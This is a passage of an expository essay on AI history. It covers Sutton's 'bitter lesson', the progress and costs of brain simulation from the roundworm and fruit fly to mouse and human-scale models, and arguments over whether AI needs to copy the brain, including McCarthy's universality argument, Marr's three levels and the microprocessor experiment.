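
These two companies are the best evidence for the third premise. They set out to build general AI when many researchers still found the goal embarrassing, and within about ten years OpenAI had built systems far more general than Cyc or Soar. But people cite them because they succeeded. Vicarious, an American company whose founders also wanted to build human-level AI, started in the same year as DeepMind and was sold in 2022 to a sister company of Google that makes software for industrial robots. A fair test would have to count all the companies like Vicarious, and nobody has a complete list.

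### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton offered an explanation of why some of these attempts did so much better than others. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that the most effective methods in AI have been general ones that can use ever more computing power, and he named two, search and learning.

Sutton argued from the history of AI, using chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into a program. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. As computing became cheaper, others overtook them with simpler methods that used much more of it. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the researchers who lost had often wanted their own, more human-like approach to win.

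Cyc fits this pattern well. Lenat believed that relying on machine learning from the start was an attempt to get a "free lunch", and that somebody had to do the hard work of writing down the knowledge. The cost of adding a rule to Cyc fell from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, but the cost of computing fell far more over the same decades. The approach Lenat rejected therefore improved much faster than his own.

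There are several good objections to Sutton's argument:

- The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still supplying a lot of the ingenuity. The networks that recognise images, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.
- Computing power is not much use without something to learn from. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that a Go program can play itself as often as it likes, whereas many real problems come with little data. A hospital can't generate a million more patients with a rare disease.
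- It is not clear that language models support the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they get most of their knowledge from things people wrote. Sutton himself made this point in his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.
- Hand-built logic has turned out to be useful after all. Lenat and Marcus's last paper proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc. The mathematical proofs of 2026 relied on a combination of roughly this sort, although Lean, the program that checked them, contains no common sense.

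The first two objections limit the lesson without refuting it. Design and data matter, but designs that can use more computing and data have still tended to outperform others.

Sutton was writing about general methods rather than general aims, which matters for the third premise. All four of his examples are narrow tasks. Researchers learned to use large amounts of computing by trying to win at chess or transcribe speech. Lenat aimed at general intelligence throughout, but he chose a method that could not make much use of computing. Like critics of narrow AI, Sutton argues against building a lot of specialised knowledge into a program, but his lesson doesn't suggest that people should stop working on narrow tasks.

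### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of the aim

Ideally, a test of how much the aim matters would compare two groups with the same money, methods and computers, one working toward general AI and the other on applications. The real cases differ in several ways at once.

| Work | Aim | Main method | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, from 1957 | General | Search guided by differences | US military and universities |
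| Cyc, from 1984 | General | Hand-written knowledge | Companies, then government and business customers |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Narrow | Very fast search | IBM |
| The transformer, 2017 | Mainly translation | Learning from text | Google |
| OpenAI's language models, from 2018 | General | Learning from text | Donors, then investors and customers |

The researchers behind GPS, Cyc and OpenAI all aimed for general intelligence, but their results were very different, so a general aim is not enough. Computing changed even more than the methods did. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A computer that did a million a second, a respectable speed for a researcher's machine when Lenat started Cyc in 1984, would have needed about ten billion years. More people working directly on general AI at that time could not have trained a model like GPT-3, whatever they believed about learning.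 They might have found better methods sooner, but nobody knows how much difference that would have made before computers were fast enough.

The nearest thing to a fair comparison is between Google and OpenAI after 2017. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and the company had more money, data and computers. But OpenAI was the first to turn the transformer into GPT-3 and then into a product that anyone could talk to. OpenAI's aim of building general AI plausibly helped, because it gave the company more reason to spend millions of dollars finding out what a much larger language model could do.

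But Google also owned DeepMind, which had been pursuing general AI for longer than OpenAI. DeepMind's best-known work in those years was on games and on predicting the shapes of proteins, and it published its first very large language model in late 2021, more than a year after GPT-3. Its researchers were at least as committed to general AI as OpenAI's, but they had chosen a different approach to reaching it.

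## How far brain simulation has come

DeepMind and OpenAI had to guess which methods might lead to general intelligence. Simulating a brain seems to avoid this guesswork, because the human brain already works and a good enough copy should work too. Brain simulation could have held AI back only by using up a lot of money or talent, and it has used little of either. Even very small nervous systems have turned out to be hard to simulate.

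### Mapping, recording and running a model

To simulate a particular nervous system, researchers need a map of its connections, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both.

Mapping the connections between neurons requires dead tissue. The first connectome, of a roundworm, took about 15 years because researchers had to trace neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still correct its mistakes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, software identified about 16,000 cells, and the researchers had fully corrected the tracings of only 104 when they released the data.

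Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Scientists most often alter the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows in, which happens when they fire, and film the glow through a microscope. A whole-brain film usually has 1 to 30 images a second, so a neuron can fire several times between images. Nobody has individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The best results are about half the neurons in a worm and perhaps 80% of the brain in a young zebrafish. In mice, researchers have filmed a million neurons at once, but only near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light.

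Running the model is the part that most resembles ordinary AI research, and most whole-brain models use a very simple neuron.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a container that fills with electric charge and slowly leaks. Its voltage *V* changes according to this equation:

τ d*V*/d*t* = *RI* − (*V* − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ)

*I* is the incoming current, *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and *V*ᵣₑₛₜ is the voltage when there is no input. The time constant τ is larger if the charge leaks more slowly. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and *V* drops back to *V*ᵣₑₛₜ.

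A computer solves this in small steps of length Δ*t*:

new *V* = *V* + (Δ*t* ÷ τ) × [*RI* − (*V* − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ)]

Suppose a neuron rests at −50 millivolts and fires at −40, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a steady input that makes *RI* equal to 16 millivolts. With steps of 5 milliseconds, the first step adds 5/20 × 16 = 4 millivolts, which brings the voltage to −46. The leak then begins to work against the input:

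| Step | Voltage before | Input minus leak | Voltage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 16 − 0 = 16 | −46 |
| 2 | −46 | 16 − 4 = 12 | −43 |
| 3 | −43 | 16 − 7 = 9 | −40.75 |
| 4 | −40.75 | 16 − 9.25 = 6.75 | −39.06, so it fires and returns to −50 |

If the input were half as strong, the voltage would rise slowly toward −42 and the neuron would never fire. Real simulations typically use time steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it reaches, by an amount that depends on the connection's strength.

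This model needs only about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. More detailed models calculate the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, which can take more than a thousand operations. Some also divide each neuron into compartments so that its branches can behave differently. Nobody knows how much of this detail matters. In 2008, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain might take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much detail is needed.

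### What a connectome leaves out

The connection strengths missing from a connectome may be partly recoverable from the images, because larger synapses in the mouse cortex are reliably stronger. Neurons also release molecules that drift away and affect cells they have no synapse with, and the images show much less about this chemical signalling. The worm alone has more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of such molecules. In one experiment, researchers switched on worm neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of this signalling outside the synapses.

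A connectome also records a single moment in an animal's life. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, a simulation based on a fixed connectome can't learn. To learn, it would need rules for how experience changes the strength of each connection and how easily each neuron fires. One animal's connectome may also be a poor guide to another's. Even between roundworms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ.

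### Blue Brain and IBM's "cat-scale" simulation

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using an IBM supercomputer. He wanted to model a piece of rat cortex in great biological detail, and in 2009 he told a conference audience that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years.

Markram's team filled a virtual block of cortex with 60 types of neuron, at densities other researchers had measured. They had no connectome to work from, so they put synapses where the branches of two neurons passed close together, then removed many until the totals matched those in real tissue. A version released in 2024 had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. When the team simulated the movement of a whisker, the model's activity resembled recordings from real animals.

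The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model's connections are realistic only in a statistical sense. It is like a city map that has the right number of streets and junctions but doesn't match any actual city. The model's resemblance to recordings is also weaker evidence than it seems, since very different settings can produce similar activity.

In November 2009, an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a much larger simulation, with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. Some news reports said that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Markram sent an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and copied it to journalists. He called the announcement a hoax and said that the simulation was nowhere near as complex as an ant's brain, because its neurons were points with none of the branches and membrane chemistry of real ones.

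Markram was right that the number of neurons is very little evidence that a simulation resembles a cat's brain. IBM's simulation could not see, hunt or do anything else a cat does. But Modha's team had mainly shown that a supercomputer could handle a network of that size, which was useful to know. Markram was also running a rival project on IBM's machines, so he wasn't a neutral critic. His model had far more detail in each neuron, but like Modha's team, he was guessing at the wiring.

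### The Human Brain Project

In 1973 Lighthill recommended that funders support computer studies of the brain. Forty years later, in January 2013, the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Markram and his partners promised to work toward a simulation of the whole human brain, which they said would help explain brain diseases and inspire new kinds of computer. According to Asterisk, many people thought at the time that this was unrealistic.

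In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more added their names. The project's leaders had just dropped most research on cognition, such as how the brain remembers and makes decisions, from the core of their plans. The signatories argued that the approach was too narrow and the management not open enough, and asked for an independent review. If the review didn't lead to changes, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on neuroscience more broadly.

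A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project abolished the three-member executive committee on which Markram sat, brought back research on cognition, and increasingly concentrated on building shared databases and computing services.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 with a total budget of about €600 million, of which the EU had paid roughly €400 million. The €1 billion that people still quote was the planned budget. The money paid for a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, brain-inspired computers and many scientific papers. The project did fairly well by its later, more modest aims, but it did not produce the simulated human brain it had promised in order to win the funding. According to Asterisk, this failure left a stigma on all brain simulation.

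### Did these projects take money from other research?

The 2014 letter argued that the Human Brain Project would divert money from the rest of neuroscience, rather than from AI research. This was a reasonable concern, because the plan relied on national governments for about half its money, and those governments also funded ordinary neuroscience. But the project spent much of its budget on ordinary neuroscience, especially after 2015, so the net loss to the rest of the field was probably much less than €600 million.

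There is much less evidence that AI lost anything. The Commission's share came from a budget for future information technologies, and six projects reached the final round. One of the four losers was a plan for robot companions to help people in daily life. Without the Human Brain Project, this plan might have won, but it would have competed with three others and was not a project to build general AI.

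IBM's work was part of a DARPA programme to develop chips that worked more like brains. It led in 2014 to TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons. The money would more likely have gone to other chips than to research on general intelligence. Blue Brain was a neuroscience project funded mostly by Swiss public money, and there is no sign that this money would otherwise have gone to AI.

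The sums were also small by the standards of the AI industry. Google reportedly paid around £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, close to what the Human Brain Project spent in a decade. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every four days.

### The roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of the connections between them, called a connectome, since 1986 and have been planning whole-brain simulations since the 1990s, but no one has yet built a faithful one.

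In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted when someone poked its head. They didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that gave the right reaction. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed virtual body and a set of neuron models that can produce basic crawling. David Dalrymple, who was working on a parallel project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he gave up his project in 2012.

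The best recent model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, and its virtual body zigzags toward food as a real worm does. Signals run in a full loop from the surroundings to the neurons to the muscles and back, which OpenWorm had not achieved. But the model does little else, while a real worm also learns, sleeps and looks for mates.

The worm's wiring is simple, but its activity is very hard to record. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 emulation report, writes in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that the body twists into shapes no current software can follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms therefore capture fewer than a third of the neurons.

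Another group trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fruit fly

The 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a connectome can yield useful predictions with very little other information. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant for the whole brain, and made it positive if the sending neuron excites others or negative if it inhibits them. They chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

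The model had no other adjustable settings. When Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of its predictions with experiments on real flies, 91% were right. For example, it correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding. But the model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The experiments tested whether signals from the senses reach the right cells, not how a fly decides what to do next.

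Flies may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault notes that connectomes vary little from fly to fly and that wiring determines much of what the brain does. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex, so the same method might work much less well there.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the result as a fly that walks, grooms its antennae and changes direction, controlled by 139,255 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It can't form memories, because its connections never change. Nexithon Technologies also credits it with "91% behavior accuracy", but this is almost certainly the score of the 2024 model, which had no body. (Shiu owns shares in Eon.)

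A walking body doesn't show that the brain model is right, since the worm-fly hybrid that Tuthill and his co-authors built could also walk. Judging Eon's fly requires knowing how much of its walking came from the brain model and how much from the software between the brain and the legs.

The male fly connectome from September 2026 allows better tests. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulation can follow a signal from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles.

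Within days of its release, hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing games such as *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) also lists parallel parking and trading Bitcoin. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not run the full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs. Some programmers had put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and others had used backpropagation to adjust its connections.

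With that much training, almost any large network might learn the game, so the videos don't show that a fly's wiring is good at it. A simple check is to shuffle the connections at random and train again. If the shuffled network played just as well, the connectome would have contributed nothing. Mineault still liked the demonstrations because they got the public interested in real data, and he thinks some of the experiments may lead to real science. He also stressed that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious.

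### From mouse cortex to human scale

In November 2025, the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and several Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex. Dueweke (2025), writing for the institute, reports that the simulation had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions, and ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model divides each neuron into many compartments, so it has the kind of detail that Markram found missing in IBM's simulation.

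Researchers have mapped the individual connections in only a tiny part of the mouse brain, so the team had to estimate most of the model's wiring from more general data. The published demonstration shows the cortex at rest. Dueweke therefore goes too far in calling the model a "virtual copy" of the cortex. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, more carefully calls it a technical milestone that shows larger models are possible.

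Scientists have learned more about the brain from an older and much smaller Allen Institute model. It covers one column of the mouse's visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons, most of them simple ones around the edge. The researchers gave it moving patterns as input and compared its responses with recordings from real mice. Other groups' experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about how the neurons connect. When another study found that the model's responses didn't match a different kind of recording, researchers changed the connection strengths and added missing feedback to improve the match.

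At the other extreme, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain and had roughly a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron. Its wiring came from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so each point covered a huge number of neurons. Like IBM's cat-scale simulation, the model matched a brain's neuron count without reproducing its detailed wiring.

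### How much computing a brain would need

The 2025 emulation report estimates that a simply modeled mouse neuron and its synapses need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A GPU with 288 gigabytes, the largest the report mentions, could therefore hold roughly 10 to 19 million neurons. Schons allows more memory and estimates that a mouse brain would need 20 GPUs and a human brain 20,000.

| | Mouse | Human |
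|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Memory needed | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |
| 288-gigabyte GPUs needed just to hold the model | 4–7 | about 3,500–10,400 |
| Schons's estimate of GPUs | 20 | 20,000 |
| Neurons per GPU on his estimate | 3.5 million | 4.3 million |

Actual simulations are close to this. The Fudan model had about 6 million neurons per GPU. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo 'Almost-Unlimited Size' Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes a University of Sussex model of a monkey's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons on a single GPU. The Sussex researchers saved memory by recalculating each connection whenever it was needed.

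Estimates of processing speed are less consistent. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 0.1 quadrillion operations a second for a mouse brain, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives 5 to 10 quadrillion. The lower figure fits their estimate of 0.3 to 4 million operations a second for each neuron, or 0.02 to 0.28 quadrillion for 70 million neurons. The main limit is data transfer rather than processing speed, because GPUs in a large simulation spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

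All these figures are for simple neurons that cannot form long-term memories, so a faithful emulation could need far more. But by 2024 the AI company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, five times as many as Schons thinks a simple human-scale model needs.

### How much a map would cost

The average cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. This is still far too expensive for large brains:

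| | Neurons | Cost at $100 a neuron | Cost per neuron that would allow a $1 billion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 140,000 | $14 million | about $7,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | about $14 |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | about 1 cent |

Mouse neurons are bigger and have more branches, and correcting the software's tracing of a single one can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and correcting the map would cost $7 to $21 billion. Schons puts the current cost of correction at about $1,000 a neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain.

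Nevertheless, Schons now thinks that a complete mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 a neuron. He bases this on three recent advances. A Google program called PATHFINDER cuts the human work of correction about eightyfold. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue enough to use cheaper light microscopes. They can also give neurons protein "barcodes" so that software can tell them apart by colour. Each of these has worked on small samples, but nobody has yet combined them on a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in his essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

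He multiplies by a thousand to get about $100 billion for a human brain. At current speeds, scanning one would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a similar figure, 190,000 years of microscope time, but it describes a projected scan of a whole mouse brain as already completed.

### Why data is the bottleneck

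*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the emulation report, concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The worm is the best evidence for this. Schons estimates that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six worms, so if computing power had been the problem, scientists would have had a working worm simulation decades ago.

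The most valuable data combine a connectome with recordings from the same animal, because together they show what a particular piece of wiring does. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish as it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The work took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million.

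Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, disagrees about the bottleneck. It argues that mapping has improved so much that the main difficulty now is building and testing models from the data, and that no validated model of any brain exists. The two views are closer than they sound, because checking a simulation requires recordings as well as a connectome, and recordings are the data researchers have least of. Mapping will keep improving because researchers can take as long as they like over dead tissue. Recording every neuron in a living mouse may never be possible, so they will have to learn from smaller animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

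Only a few hundred people work directly on brain emulation, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. The three-page summary puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. This figure must cover something narrower, since the US government alone spends several times that on neuroscience. Even if all of it had gone to brain simulation, it would have been a tiny fraction of the $340 billion that companies spent on AI in 2021.

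In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. Schons suggests about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s, but he says the costs could be ten times higher and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. These estimates come from people who want the work funded, and Markram's ten-year forecast from 2009 is a reason to be careful with them. Schons became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer, but he is less sure of this now because AI has been developing so quickly.

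## Whether AI needs to copy the brain

A good simulation of a human brain is probably decades away, so it matters whether AI researchers need one. Some critics think brain simulation is the wrong place to start, because the details of neurons have little to do with what makes thinking possible. Many neuroscientists, and quite a few AI researchers, reply that the brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence and that ignoring it would be foolish. The two sides agree more than they seem to, because few people who want AI to learn from the brain want to copy it neuron by neuron.

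### The argument from universal neurons

John McCarthy made the case against copying in his reply to Lighthill. In outline:

1. How to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who or what is solving it.
2. Almost any model neuron that scientists have proposed is a universal computing element, which means that enough of them, suitably connected, can carry out any computation.
3. The structure of a neuron therefore does not settle which higher-level processes are possible.
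4. Researchers can therefore study those processes without first finding out how neurons work.

McCarthy cited Marvin Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis for the claim about universality. The claim is plausible because one of the perceptron's units can compute NAND ("not and"), a function from which engineers can build any logic circuit in a digital computer. If the unit has two inputs, both with a weight of −1, and a threshold of −1.5, the weighted sum is 0, −1 or −2, depending on how many inputs are 1. The unit therefore outputs 1 (yes) unless both inputs are 1.

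One such unit can't tell whether exactly one of two dots is dark, as Minsky and Papert proved. Four NAND units can:

| Dots *a* and *b* | *P* = NAND(*a*, *b*) | *Q* = NAND(*a*, *P*) | *R* = NAND(*b*, *P*) | Answer = NAND(*Q*, *R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new ability comes entirely from the connections, because all four units are the same.

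A more realistic neuron can also compute NAND. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in the earlier example fires only if its input exceeds 10 millivolts. If it gets a steady input of 20 millivolts, and two neighbours each subtract 6 when active, its total input is 20, 14 or 8 millivolts, so it fires unless both neighbours are active. A circuit of these neurons could therefore compute whatever a circuit of the simpler units could.

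Universality shows what is possible with unlimited parts and time, but not how many parts a task needs, how much energy they use or how easily they learn. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate one detailed model of a cortical neuron. An engineer could replace the neuron with such a network, as McCarthy would have expected, but would need many artificial units to do the work of a single cell. The details of neurons may therefore matter a good deal for building an efficient machine.

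McCarthy's premise that methods depend on the problem is less well supported. Deep Blue played chess by searching far more positions than any person could, so the best method evidently also depends on the solver's speed and memory. This helps his conclusion, however, because a machine with different strengths has less reason to imitate a person.

McCarthy also thought that theories about neurons left out most of what mattered. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that neurons which are active together form groups, called cell assemblies, that underlie thought. McCarthy answered that 20 years of trying to program machines to learn had made it implausible that such groups would learn much without some additional organisation. He was right, because modern neural networks have a training objective and a way of working out which connections caused an error, and neither follows from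 the properties of a single unit.

### Birds, feathers and fan noise

People who argue against copying the brain often compare AI with aviation. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that artificial flight succeeded when inventors stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and learning about aerodynamics. Aeroplanes have wings, as birds do, but the wings don't flap or have feathers.

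The history of flight is more complicated. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, based his 1889 book about flight on studies of birds. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers controlled their own aircraft by twisting its wings. Yet Orville Wright said decades later that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning to fly from birds to learning magic from a magician, because it is much easier to see how a trick works when you already know what to look for.

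Aircraft fly without feathers, which is a good argument against requiring AI to copy the brain in every detail, but it doesn't show that studying the brain is a waste of time. The comparison also makes AI research look more advanced than it is. Aircraft designers could measure lift and drag and had a growing theory of both. AI has no theory as good as aerodynamics, so its researchers have more reason to study the brain, the one working example of general intelligence.

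David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, also used birds to make a point about brains. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system, and adding two numbers illustrates them:

- The computational level is the problem the system solves, which here is finding the sum.
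- The algorithmic level is how it represents the problem and what steps it takes, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying.
- The implementation level is the physical machinery, which might be transistors in a calculator or neurons in a child.

A child and a calculator can solve the same problem, and may even take the same steps, using completely different machinery. Researchers who simulate the brain copy its machinery, hoping to reproduce its steps as well, while those who build brain-inspired AI try to copy the steps and run them on whatever machinery is convenient.

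Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, mocked copying the wrong things with a parable about aliens who try to duplicate a computer and copy the noise of its fan. A computer needs its fan, but the noise is only a by-product. Lenat's objection applies to imitating people as well as brains. For example, the limit on short-term memory that Sutherland mentioned may be a by-product that AI doesn't need to copy.

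The parable shows that someone who copies a system without understanding it may spend a lot of effort on things that don't matter, such as a computer's fan noise. It doesn't show that copying would fail, since a perfect copy of the computer would still compute.

### The microprocessor experiment

Scientists need reliable ways of analysing a brain to separate its important features from the noise. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested popular neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understood, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

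They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s used in the Apple I, a version of which ran the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring of all 3,510 transistors, which gave the chip a complete connectome. That team's simulation was accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three kinds of behaviour and recorded every transistor as each game started up. Then they analysed the chip as if it were a brain:

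- They removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference and removing 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Some transistors were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, but it would be wrong to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. They perform simple operations that this game happened to need.
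- They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few responded strongly to particular brightnesses, as some neurons seem to, although none of the examples they examined was directly related to pixel brightness.
- They averaged the activity in different areas of the chip and found rhythms that looked quite like brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
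- They looked for a few patterns that could account for most of the activity. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was correct, but it explained little about how the chip processes information.

Students of electrical engineering learn that a microprocessor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a stored value or communicates with the outside world. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, but none of the methods led to that description, even though they had complete data.

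The task they chose may have been too hard, since starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. They accept that a simpler task, such as repeating one calculation, would have made the removals more informative, but add that neuroscientists also struggle to find tasks that use only one part of the brain. Most of the many differences they list between a brain and a chip should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor and no randomness.

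The experiment is not evidence against brain simulation. The simulated chip ran *Donkey Kong* because its makers knew the wiring and exactly how a transistor behaves. They didn't need to understand the chip's overall design. The results are more discouraging for people who want to borrow ideas from the brain, because they would need to understand it first, and more data may not be enough for that.

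### What AI took from neuroscience

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and three colleagues argued in a 2017 article, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, that the brain is useful to AI research as a source of new ideas and a check on existing ones. If an AI technique is also found in the brain, that is some evidence that it could be part of a general system. They were interested mainly in Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, and contrasted their approach with the Blue Brain Project's. They said that engineers need not insist on biological realism, so they could accept nearly all of McCarthy's argument.

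The convolutional network, which made computers much better at recognising images, is the best example of AI successfully borrowing an idea from neuroscience. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, trace it to experiments on cats by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. Around 1960 Hubel and Wiesel found neurons that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the cat's view, and others that responded to the same edge over a slightly wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of these two types of neuron. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989.

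Each unit in a convolutional network takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and all the units that detect the same feature have the same weights. LeCun's pictures were 16 by 16 pixels, so a unit connected to the whole picture would have needed 256 weights. A unit connected to a 5 by 5 patch needs 25, and the network can use the same 25 everywhere, so if it learns to recognise an edge in one corner, it can recognise that edge in any other. The engineers borrowed the small patches from the visual cortex and added the shared weights to suit a computer. Real neurons have no known way of keeping their synapses identical across the cortex.

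In reinforcement learning, ideas have gone both ways. Psychologists had long known that animals repeat actions that bring rewards. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into methods by which a program learns from its own surprise:

surprise = reward received + reward still expected − reward expected before

Suppose a monkey unexpectedly gets a drop of juice worth 1. Its surprise is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned to expect the juice, the surprise is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't arrive, the surprise is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. They fire more for unexpected juice, fire at their usual rate for expected juice and go quiet when expected juice doesn't come.

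Zador and colleagues write that both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. They are right about behaviour, but Sutton and Barto had their algorithm before anyone used it to explain the dopamine recordings. In this case AI helped neuroscience, and the recordings then provided the kind of check Hassabis and colleagues had in mind.

Other important methods owe much less to the brain. Backpropagation uses calculus to work backwards from an error at the output and calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general technique in 1970 to track rounding errors in calculations. Some of the people who later popularised it for neural networks were psychologists interested in the mind. But in 1989 Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, objected that real brains were unlikely to work this way, because neurons would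 need some way to send detailed error signals back along their connections. Backpropagation's later success came mostly from faster computers and more data.

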